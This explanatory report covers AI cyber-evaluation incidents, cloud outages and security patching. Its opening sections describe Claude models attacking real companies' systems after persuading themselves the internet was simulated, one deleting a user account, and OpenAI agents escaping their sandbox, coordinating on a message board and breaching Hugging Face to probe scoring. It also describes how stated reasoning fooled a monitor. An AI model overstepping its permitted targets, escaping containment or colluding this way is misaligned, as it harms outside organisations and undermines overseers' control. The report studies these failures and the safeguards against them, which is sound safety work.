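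Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first flagged the 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in a second stage. A person reading one transcript a minute without a break would need more than 17 years to do the same. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

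This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, but it doesn't show how many the search might have missed. Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like, so finding them again was an easy test. Even if it hadn't known, a search that catches only half of incidents would have a one in 16 chance of catching all four. Anthropic could measure the miss rate better by hiding a variety of simulated break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. Some of them should contain no obvious web address, because the second stage is never applied to anything the first stage discards.

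A model's written reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model had written that everything was simulated. With the reasoning hidden, the monitor flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model, because the monitor had relied on what that model wrote about the harm it was causing to catch the incident. Reviewing each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, would have caught both incidents.

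Other evaluators face the same problem. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### When the targets looked real

In July Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The company argued that Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the exercise. It added that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised that they were not.

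By September, Anthropic thought this was too generous. Its researchers had restarted the transcripts from various points, sometimes after changing the evidence the model saw, to see whether it would act differently. They concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. Anthropic also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

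Mythos 5 had the most worrying results. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger evidence affected its stated reasoning more than its actions. Adding signs of a real system just before it committed to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. Stating bluntly that the server was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by that route.

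Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, so more proof that it was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

The internal research model did better, though partly by luck. It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a replica, but it stopped after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic reran the transcript from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

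The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise when its target became unreachable, but the command for giving up didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into someone else's machine without questioning whether it had permission.

The models faced different tasks, so the incidents alone can't show which is safest. Anthropic therefore built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only after concluding that the environment was simulated. They might therefore behave better towards a real company, but testers shouldn't rely on that.

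### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Unlike Claude, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal package service. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to get out.

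OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

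The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and OpenAI linked its model to the intrusion on 20 July.

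OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders following up a security alert found agents in an ExploitGym run communicating through the package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the package service. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet.

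Better alarms alone wouldn't have solved this problem. The alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, led staff to the right evaluation, but they let it continue.

### Whether anyone lost service

Neither developer reports an outage at any organisation its models entered, but their accounts don't rule one out. Opus 4.7 stopped when the company's system "ceased responding". The attack may have crashed the system, an automatic defence may have blocked the model, or something unrelated may have failed. Anthropic doesn't say which, or whether the company's customers noticed anything.

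Opus 4.7 also deleted a user account. If the account belonged to a customer, that customer lost the service even though the company's overall availability hardly changed. Anthropic doesn't say whose account it was or whether the company restored it.

In its summary of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI describes agents running code on dozens of servers and obtaining private data and credentials, but doesn't say whether the platform slowed down or stopped for its users. Cleaning up after such an intrusion can also cause disruption, because replacing credentials and rebuilding servers may interrupt a service that the attacker left running.

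The only outage OpenAI confirms affected its own package service, which became unavailable late on 4 July because of the agents' sustained, heavy use. This denial of service was accidental and happened during a test of something else. OpenAI then took the service offline to deal with the intrusion. The company says its products remained available to customers throughout.

### What a safe exercise needs

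After its incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company added several more layers before resuming.

Anthropic now asks its partners to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. The trial run should take place without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment. Trying to open a public website would probably have revealed the fault in Irregular's environment. But passing such a check shows only that the known ways out are closed. OpenAI had also tested its environment, and its agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

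The model also needs a list of permitted targets. Anthropic now recommends telling it "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the recommended wording still applies, but the other is false and may encourage the model to treat whatever it finds as simulated.

However, a written limit can become less effective during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when Anthropic reminded it of the permitted targets immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Some of the runs in these incidents lasted around 2,000 actions, so the network should also block connections to anything that isn't on the list of permitted targets.

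Agents are more likely to cause trouble when given impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that each task has a solution. Giving agents a working way to give up would also help. When Anthropic let its research model give up without penalty, the model did so in every rerun, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

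Live monitoring is harder in a hacking test than elsewhere because the model is supposed to attack things. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript they checked, including many before Claude reached the internet. A monitor with a list of permitted targets can do the simpler job of checking whether an action stays within that list. Anthropic's new monitor checks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the run and alerts a person.

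Like duplicate copies of a service, layers of defence protect much less if one fault can defeat several of them. Mythos 5 justified its attack partly by claiming that everything was simulated, and the same claim misled the monitor that read its reasoning. A monitor that checked only network connections would have avoided this common-cause failure.

Someone must also have the authority to stop the exercise and a rule for when to do so. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one compromised server process to administrative access across several clusters of machines. A 30-minute limit could have prevented most of the intrusion, provided an alarm sounded near the start. The shutdown must also cover every copy of the model. OpenAI reported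 that it had shut down all work with the affected group of models by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

Finally, the testers need a contact at each organisation they might harm. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations the following Monday. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed the intrusion, and on 30 July it was still trying to reach the third. It has since notified everyone affected, but its published rules for partners include nothing about arranging contacts in advance.

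Testers can't keep a contact for every organisation on the internet, but they could list the most likely victims, such as companies whose names resemble the fictional target's, public software libraries and the cloud providers hosting neighbouring machines. They could also rename the fictional target if they find a real company with the same name.

These precautions may make a test less realistic. A model with internet access can look up information and use outside tools as a real attacker would, so a test without it may underestimate what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Microsoft can let its human red team attack a live cloud because the team knows what it mustn't touch and can be expected to stop. Until models are as dependable as that team, a test with internet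 access needs a monitor that can end the run before an unauthorised action affects anyone else.

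## Two Microsoft outages, one begun by an attack and one without an attacker

Microsoft's red team has to stop before it takes a service down, so Microsoft usually has to predict what would have happened next. Real outages provide some of that evidence. In July 2024, customers lost access to parts of Azure and Microsoft 365 soon after a flood of hostile traffic. In November 2026, Microsoft 365 failed around the world for almost 24 hours without any attacker. In both cases, automatic systems meant to keep services running helped spread the failure.

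### July 2024: after the flood

The attackers targeted Azure's content delivery network and Azure Front Door, a service that receives visitors' traffic at nearly 200 locations and passes it on to applications. They used a SYN flood. In this kind of attack, attackers send huge numbers of SYNs, the messages that ask a server to open a connection, but never complete the connections, so the servers waste memory waiting.

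Microsoft first said that an error in its defences had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it", according to ThreatDown's *Azure outage was DDoS attack made worse by failed mitigation*. Microsoft's preliminary review, available in full in Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024), gives a different sequence of events. All times are UTC on 30 July.

1. From 10:15 to 10:45, the flood hit several sites. Azure's defences dealt with it automatically, and customers noticed little.
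2. At 11:45, the defences were standing down and returning traffic to its normal routes. A local power cut had disrupted the system that controls the defences at one European site, so the routes there couldn't change. Traffic within Europe kept passing through the defences, which would have been harmless by itself.
3. Some network devices lacked a setting, an unrelated mistake that nobody had noticed. As a result, traffic from outside Europe also went to the defences in Europe. The congestion caused slow and failed connections in several regions.
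4. At 11:47, Microsoft's monitors detected the problem.
5. By 13:58, engineers had corrected the routing and ended most of the disruption. A smaller group of customers had occasional timeouts until 19:43.

On this account, "amplified" is misleading, because the flood had been over for an hour when the outage began. The defences withstood the attack and the failure came during the return to normal, so a test that stopped when the flood ended would have been recorded as a success.

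Detection took two minutes, but ending most of the disruption took another two hours and eleven minutes. SecurityWeek, citing the BBC, reported that the outage lasted roughly ten hours and affected water utilities, courts and banks. Microsoft's times add up to just under eight hours, and connections failed only intermittently even during the worst two hours.

Microsoft soon added the missing setting. It also planned better monitoring for defences that still carry traffic but can no longer receive instructions. This condition is easy to overlook because the defences look healthy when only traffic is checked.

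### November 2026: a defect from July

Microsoft also revised its first explanation of the November outage. On 13 November it blamed an earlier upgrade to its network's capacity, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*. By then the failure of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, had disrupted organisations in more than 70 countries. Courts postponed cases, and a British pharmacists' association warned that prescriptions might be delayed. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the outage.

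In a preliminary report on 15 November and a final one five days later, Microsoft traced the outage to a defect in Windows. In July it had installed an update on its network gateway servers, the machines through which users connect to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services. The update fixed an earlier problem but introduced a scalability defect, meaning one that appears only when a server has a lot to do. In Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version, three conditions then combined to trigger the defect:

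- Planned maintenance had reduced the gateway's capacity.
- Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, had moved to the gateway that Exchange Online uses.
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. Its accounts differ in some details. In the preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the servers, to an unrelated fault the day before. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described an interaction between the July software, a newer update and a change in traffic, according to IANS's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* (2026). The newer update may have been part of the planned maintenance.

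The timeline below, in UTC, combines details from Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026).

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 November, about 01:00 | Teams traffic moves automatically to Exchange Online's gateway, and isolated servers begin to fail |
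| 16:20 | Engineers receive a high-priority alert about Exchange Online |
| By about 18:20 | More than 80% of the gateway's servers have stopped responding |
| 19:20 | Engineers have worked out that total traffic hasn't risen and that missing servers are overloading the rest |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other early fixes have failed |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers start to install a fix that works |
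| 14:17 | Webmail is back to normal worldwide |
| 16:10 | The outage officially ends |

The alert arrived just as the outage became widespread, but scattered servers had already been failing for 15 hours, so whether detection was good depends on which point it is measured from. A large cloud service always has some broken servers, so it was hard to recognise that these had something in common.

### How a few lost servers bring down the rest

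Microsoft calls the November outage a cascading failure, meaning that the surviving parts failed because they took on load they couldn't handle. Suppose ten servers share the traffic equally and each runs at 70% of its capacity, so together they do the work of seven full servers. If three fail, the other seven run at 100% and can just handle the traffic. If a fourth fails, the remaining six each face 117%. That overload is enough to make them fail in turn, which raises the load on the survivors to 140%, then 175%, and so on.

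Restarting the servers one at a time doesn't help. The first to come back has to handle the work of seven, plus any requests that have piled up, and fails again. Microsoft's engineers had this problem for hours. People and programs that immediately retry a failed request add to the load. This is one reason to wait longer before each new attempt, as Microsoft advised customers to do after the 2024 outage.

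Load shedding, which means deliberately refusing some requests, can stop the cascade, which may otherwise soon leave everyone without the service. If the system in the example refused one request in seven, the six remaining servers would run at 100% and about 86% of requests would still get an answer.

A hidden defect makes the usual calculation of spare capacity wrong. If the ten servers seize up at 80% of their supposed capacity, they can handle the loss of one, which raises the load to 78%, but not of two, which raises it to 88%. Microsoft was in a similar position. Losing 14% of its servers increased the load on the others by about 16%. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it still "had sufficient capacity headroom", which would have been true if the servers had worked properly.

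Two protections did not contain the failure as they should have. Microsoft separates the gateway's servers into units so that trouble in one region won't reach another, but the failure crossed those boundaries because of what the preliminary report called "a separate issue". Microsoft also has two independent gateways of different designs. Microsoft Teams can switch between them, but Exchange Online can't "for scale reasons". The second gateway therefore did not protect email, and the switch that kept Teams running put more load on the servers that email needed.

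A similar loop had disrupted an AI service six weeks earlier. On 29 September, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a routine deployment in Sweden emptied the caches that normally spare a service behind Azure OpenAI from repeated lookups. Traffic to that service rose to about 20 times its usual level, and its servers could no longer open connections to their database, although the database was healthy throughout. The automatic health check registered the servers themselves as faulty and restarted them, which left fewer to handle the traffic. Customers had errors and delays for almost six hours, until engineers changed the health check.

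### Why the load tests passed

The July update passed its load tests, then spread gradually to gateway servers around the world and ran for more than three months without trouble. The defect was worse on more powerful machines, but Microsoft's tests had focused on older, weaker ones with fewer processor cores. That focus is usually sensible, since an update that works on the weakest hardware will normally work on anything better.

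The defect involved lock contention, which occurs when tasks queue for a lock. A lock is a piece of software that lets only one task at a time change some shared data. If every request needs 20 milliseconds of a core's time and must hold the lock for one of those milliseconds, each core can handle 50 requests a second, but the lock limits the whole server to 1,000.

| Server | What its cores could handle | What the lock allows | Result at full load |
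| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 cores | 400 requests a second | 1,000 | The cores are the limit, so the lock causes little trouble |
| 64 cores | 3,200 requests a second | 1,000 | Requests queue for the lock |

If the 64-core server receives 2,000 requests a second, which its cores could easily handle, the queue grows by 1,000 requests every second until the server runs out of memory. The eight-core server would never reveal this limit under any amount of traffic, because its cores would be fully busy long before reaching it. These figures are invented to illustrate how a test can push a machine to its maximum and still miss the fault.

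Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for its workplace software, said the simulated traffic in the company's labs also differed from what the servers later received, The Straits Times reported. Newer test machines would therefore fix only part of the problem, because the tests also need the mix of requests that arrives when Teams and Exchange Online share a gateway.

### The response and "Code Red"

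Microsoft's engineers restarted servers, tried to bypass components that seemed to be at fault, and moved traffic elsewhere. They also reversed recent updates, the standard remedy for a sudden failure, but the defect was four months old. Microsoft admitted that its automated recovery had not been designed for so many unresponsive servers. Engineers eventually wrote an update that returned the Windows code to its earlier state, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. They installed it on one group of servers after another, beginning in the Asia-Pacific region.

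Reuters later saw internal memos about the response and described them in *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026), a story carried by Claims Journal. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that engineers had worked in a "fog of war". They exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats, an average of about one every eight seconds during the outage. Diagnostic data was scattered across separate tracking systems, and the engineers struggled to keep a shared understanding of the possible causes and of what they had decided.

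Microsoft declared a "Code Red", which makes preventing and handling such failures the top priority for its Microsoft 365 engineers. The memos set a target of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour. Silver outlined five streams of work, including shedding load, separating traffic by region, and recovering faster. Microsoft also plans to use AI agents to help engineers interpret diagnostic data.

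The one-hour target is ambitious. In November, engineers took three hours to establish that missing servers, rather than extra traffic, were overloading the gateway. Once they had a working fix, fully restoring webmail everywhere took almost seven more hours. An hour is rarely long enough to understand an unfamiliar defect, write a repair and install it around the world, so meeting the target depends on measures that work whatever the cause, such as refusing some requests or isolating a region. The diagnostic agents would also need to run independently of Microsoft 365, because the outage disrupted its AI assistant, Copilot, along with other products.

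George Gerchow, a security executive, argued in Castro's *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (2026) that the memos showed a failure of people and process as well as code. He thought the hard part would be keeping engineers on the work for months after press coverage faded. According to Smith, Microsoft had completed nine corrective steps by 22 November and had 13 to go. Some of the remaining steps run into 2027, and others have no date.

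### What one day does to a year's availability

One 24-hour outage in a year leaves a service available 99.73% of the time if nothing else goes wrong. A one-hour outage leaves it available 99.989% of the time, so even the one-hour target would narrowly miss four nines (99.99%), which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. After a day-long outage, a service that promised four nines would need about 27 years without any other downtime to bring its average back up to that level.

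Limiting the number of people affected also helps. If Microsoft had confined the November outage to one of five equal regions, average availability across all customers would have been about 99.95%. That average would not show that customers in the affected region still went a day without email and had only 99.73% availability.

The length of the outage also varied between customers. Microsoft's official duration is 23 hours and 50 minutes, but Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, puts the disruption to his organisation's email at nearly 18 hours, which works out at 99.79% availability for the year.

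Lamanna told a Code Red review that the component had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". Castro takes this to mean that tolerable failures had built up over a decade. Lamanna may instead have meant that one outage used up ten years of permitted downtime. A 24-hour outage spread over ten years is 2.4 hours a year, which would fit an availability target of about 99.97%.

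### Which tests could have exposed the faults

Load testing is the only kind of exercise known to have covered a component that failed. The table therefore shows what each kind of test could have found. The public record is too incomplete to show whether Microsoft's red team or recovery drills missed anything.

| Test | July 2024 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-team exercise | Unlikely to find either fault, since neither gave an intruder a way in | Could have identified the gateway as a valuable target, but was unlikely to find the defect |
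| Load test | Unlikely to help alone, since the defences coped with the flood | Could have found the defect on newer servers with realistic traffic |
| Fault injection | Could have exposed the routing fault by cutting a site off from its controls | Could have exposed the defect by removing servers under peak load |
| Response drill | Could have shortened the two hours of repair work | Could have revealed the scattered data and the failed restarts |

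For the 2024 outage, checking the network's settings would have taken less work than any of these. The setting was already missing before the attack, so a check could have found it, and Microsoft's planned repairs included better checks for invalid configurations. Such a check works only if somebody has specified the correct settings. Fault injection doesn't require that knowledge, because engineers can watch where the traffic goes.

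Both outages required several conditions at once, which makes it hard to choose what to break in a test. Testing 50 parts one at a time takes 50 experiments, but testing every pair takes 1,225 and every group of three takes 19,600. However, the hidden faults were already in the live systems, so engineers needed to supply only the triggers. For July 2024, they could have activated the defences, cut the right site off from its controls and then tried to return to normal. For November 2026, they could have removed some servers and switched Teams to the other gateway at the busiest time of day. These events are all foreseeable, so a team could reasonably test combinations of them before trying arbitrary pairs.

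A response drill before the November outage could have shown engineers, without the real defect, that their data was in too many places and that servers couldn't restart while a backlog of traffic was waiting. They could have taken most of an isolated gateway's servers offline, kept simulated traffic coming and asked the usual on-call staff to restore the gateway. For a fair test, they would have had to withhold the cause and rule out reversing a recent update. Otherwise the staff might have recovered quickly with a remedy that doesn't work against an old defect.

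Running the November experiment on the live gateway would have been dangerous because, once the cascade had started, putting the missing servers back would not have ended the disruption, and the boundaries between regions might not have contained it. An isolated copy would be much safer, but it would need the newest servers and traffic modelled on the busiest hours, both of which Microsoft's load tests lacked.

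## How findings become fixes, and how fixes can cause outages

A test makes a service more resilient only if somebody repairs what the testers found, and repairs can themselves cause outages. A defect in an update that fixed an earlier problem caused Microsoft's November 2026 outage. That month, several officials and executives blamed a rush to fix security flaws for a series of outages at other organisations.

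### From finding to repair

Microsoft advises companies that run AI applications to observe an attack, correlate it with other evidence, fix the weakness, retest, and codify the repair (Swift, 2025, *Defender for AI services*). In the accompanying workshop, participants stage three harmless attacks in an isolated Azure account: an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules, a phishing link, and requests that seem to come from an automated scanner. Each should set off an alert. They then trace the alerts, tighten their defences, and run the attacks again, a stage Microsoft calls "Harden & Retest".

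None of the three attacks would take a service down, but the same method works for disruption. Suppose a red team finds a prompt that makes a company's chatbot write 20,000 tokens instead of the usual 500.

The engineers first have to reproduce the problem. A model's answers vary, so they need to know how often the prompt triggers it. If the prompt triggers it one time in ten, a single retest has a 90% chance of passing even if the repair did nothing. They would need 29 passing retests in a row to get that chance below 5%. They should also record the model's version and settings, because a change in either could make the problem disappear for a while.

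Developers then rate the problem to decide how urgently to repair it. A standard severity score doesn't reflect how many services depend on the faulty part. For disruption, hours lost per user is a more useful measure. A flaw with a 1% chance each year of taking everyone offline for 24 hours causes an average loss of 0.24 hours per user per year. For a flaw that stops a tenth of users for ten minutes every month, the average loss is 0.2 hours. Users lose about the same amount of time to each, even though the monthly problem would generate complaints all year and the rare outage might never come up in a meeting.

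Swift advises fixing a flaw with the smallest effective control, such as a filter, a narrower permission or a rate limit. A small change is less likely to break something else, and limiting each user's tokens is a much smaller change than retraining the chatbot's model. But a repair can be too small, like a filter that blocks only the red team's exact wording. It would pass a retest without stopping anyone who rephrased the prompt. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when it closed the routes its test agents had used to reach the internet and the agents found another by the next day.

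The team should also add an alert for any user whose token use suddenly jumps, so that somebody notices if the repair fails. Alerts can stop working without anyone realising, so Microsoft supplies a small program that replays staged attacks on demand. Swift compares it to EICAR, a harmless file for checking antivirus software.

Swift advises retesting with the same scenario, which gives a fair comparison with the original finding. The engineers should then try reworded prompts and ordinary hard questions, since a token limit that stops the attack may also cut off honest users. If the repair works, they add it to the policies and templates they use to build new servers, because a server built from an old template would have the same flaw.

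### Shared records

Other companies can learn from a finding only if somebody publishes it. MITRE ATLAS and AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, both hold records of the 2020 Azure exercise but organise them differently.

ATLAS is mainly a catalogue of methods. MITRE gives each technique a permanent number and a grade for how well established it is, and links many techniques to equivalents in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional attacks. A defender can therefore look up a step such as copying a model out of a network and see both the AI version and the ordinary one. MITRE also keeps revising the entries. For example, it created the entry on searching technical databases in 2021 and last changed it in May 2026.

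AVID is closer to a list of faults. It lists the Azure exercise as AVID-2023-V010, under security, with the weakness at the model's deployment stage. These labels make similar cases easier to find, but AVID's record came from ATLAS, so the two records are only one piece of evidence that the exercise happened as described.

The AVID entry also has no field for a repair. AVID published it on 31 March 2023 and lists no later change, so a reader can't tell whether the weakness still exists. Records of ordinary software flaws usually name the affected versions and the version that fixes them. Records for AI services could similarly give the date of the repair and the result of the retest. Companies have a good reason not to publish a weakness before they repair it, but that reason mostly disappears after the repair.

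### Whether companies repair what they find

The best evidence of a repair comes from cases where an outsider found the flaw. The researcher who reported the predictable names in Azure Machine Learning had good reason to check Microsoft's work, and the advisory came out only after the fix, eleven months later. Most other evidence comes from the company itself. After the July 2024 outage, Microsoft reported adding the missing network setting. Its documentation also describes a procedure for retesting the red team's findings in the next exercise, but that description doesn't show whether the fixes worked.

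Nine of the 22 corrective steps for the November 2026 outage were complete by 22 November. That count doesn't measure how much safer the service is, since one step might matter more than all the others combined.

When a company announces a single repair date, it may mean the day its engineers finished the code, the day they began installing it or the day they finished installing it. Jason Henderson, who runs Microsoft's core Microsoft 365 engineering group, wrote in an internal memo that an urgent fix in a separate recent incident took five to six days to reach every server, according to a Reuters story carried by The Korea Times. If a fix spreads evenly over six days, the average server stays vulnerable for three days after the first one is safe.

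An outsider would want to know what share of findings a company fixes within, say, 30 days, and what share of those fixes fail the retest. Microsoft's accounts of its red teams don't include either figure.

### The rush to patch

Henderson wants Microsoft to safely repair its most urgent security problems worldwide within an hour of detecting them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued on television on 22 November that speed has become very important but is also dangerous (Silverman, *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*). He said AI has made it much easier for both attackers and defenders to find flaws in code, so organisations are installing patches, the small updates that fix such flaws, faster than ever before. They "can't take as much time to test" the changes, and the risk is greatest on old systems. Smith expected the danger to last for months.

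Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had given a similar warning the day before, according to *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026). Leading AI models have found thousands of flaws in recent months, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that finding flaws had improved dramatically but fixing them hadn't sped up as much.

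Installing more patches and testing each one less could plausibly cause more outages, and the two effects multiply. A company that installs 100 patches a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, should expect one such outage every ten years. If it installs 200 a year and tests them less, so that the chance rises to 0.5%, it should expect one every year.

### The outages of November 2026

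Smith's warning followed a run of outages over ten days. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) lists nine outages between 12 and 17 November. According to the reporting he collected, none involved an attack. The table combines his list with details from Silverman and the other accounts discussed below.

| Organisation | What is known | What is uncertain or undisclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
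| Microsoft 365 | A defect in a July update overloaded servers | Details of how the newer update contributed |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed an old network | Which of two sites caused the surge |
| Workday (payroll and staff records) | Its recovery site wrote to live databases | Why the recovery site could reach them |
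| Anthropic | Claude returned more errors than usual | The cause |
| United Airlines | Applications for pilots failed | The cause |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug delayed payments | Whether a recent patch introduced the bug |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Patches to the PHP programming language disrupted a classified network | Who or what found the original flaws, and whether haste mattered |
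| Apple | An internal update disrupted several services | What the update was for |
| Marriott | Customers couldn't sign in | The cause |

Only the NSA's three-day outage has been explicitly and publicly linked to security patches. That link comes from Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, and from unnamed sources, but *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) reports that the agency's own statement mentions only "scheduled routine maintenance". *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Clayton said some systems did not come back up as expected after patching.

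Matishak wrote in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) that it was still unknown on 18 November whether AI had found the PHP flaws. It is also unclear whether the NSA was in a hurry, because in October it had urged other organisations to install critical PHP patches and so may have had weeks to test its own.

The FAA's failure fits a broader version of Smith's argument, in which trouble comes from both upgrading and patching old systems. Investigators suspect a site in Arkansas where a contractor was installing a new router. Officials told ABC News that the work involved replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). The surge disrupted 17 of the agency's 22 air route control centres and grounded flights nationwide for about four hours. Replacing old cable is modernisation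 and has no obvious connection to AI's skill at finding bugs.

Workday's outage, by contrast, began with preparations for disaster recovery. Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026) quotes a notice in which Workday said it had been checking weekly maintenance on its disaster recovery site when services there "unexpectedly connected to Production databases". This left customers' data inconsistent. Workday took systems offline at about 5:15 on a Friday afternoon, US Eastern time, and restored service by 11 the next morning, nearly 18 hours later. A recovery site must closely copy the live service, so it probably also holds the addresses of the live databases. A network block between the two sites would have protected the data even if the settings were wrong. Anthropic's hacking tests went wrong in a similar way, because a supposedly closed environment had an open connection.

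Deutscher reports that Clayton attributed the outages to companies patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. Smith likewise called many of the disruptions "AI ripple effects", but he excluded Microsoft's own outage. That makes him more credible, because he could have blamed it on the same rush to patch. Vasant Dhar, another New York University professor, was less convinced by the official account and told ABC News that no one had "fully explained anything".

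The timing may be mostly coincidence. Mark Giles, research director at the company that owns Downdetector, says in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) that nothing really links the outages. Downdetector, a website where people report services that aren't working, received 6.4 million American reports in the week ending 17 November, four times as many as usual. But Microsoft's outage accounted for nearly 3.9 million of them. Without it, the total is about 2.5 million, compared with 1.6 million in a typical week, so roughly four-fifths of the excess came from an outage that Smith himself doesn't blame on rushed security patches.

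Downdetector counts an outage as large if it receives more than 50,000 reports about one company from the US in a day. These happen slightly more than once a week on average, but there were four that week. If large outages occurred at random at a rate of 1.1 a week, about one week a year would have four or more. Giles also says that outages have become less common since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years.

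These figures aren't conclusive. On 17 November, Downdetector flagged 67 American services, the most on any day of the year, compared with 16 on a typical day. Users can't see why a service failed, and a recent increase in bad patches could easily be too small to show up in a multi-year trend. The patching explanation could therefore be right about the coming months even if it explains only one of November's nine outages.

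### Whether to patch now or test first

An organisation with a new patch still has to decide when to install it. The following numbers are invented, but they show what the decision depends on. Suppose that installing a patch immediately has a 0.5% chance of causing a 24-hour outage. The expected loss is:

0.005 × 24 = 0.12 hours

A week of testing would cut the chance of an outage to 0.1%, for an expected loss of 0.024 hours. During that week, however, an attacker might use the unpatched flaw, and recovering from the attack would take 72 hours. If the chance of such an attack is *q*, the expected loss from waiting is:

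0.024 + 72*q*

Waiting is better only if this is less than 0.12, which means that *q* must be below 0.096 / 72, or about 0.13%.

| Chance of an attack during the week | Expected loss if patching now (hours) | Expected loss if testing first (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.13% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 3.62 |

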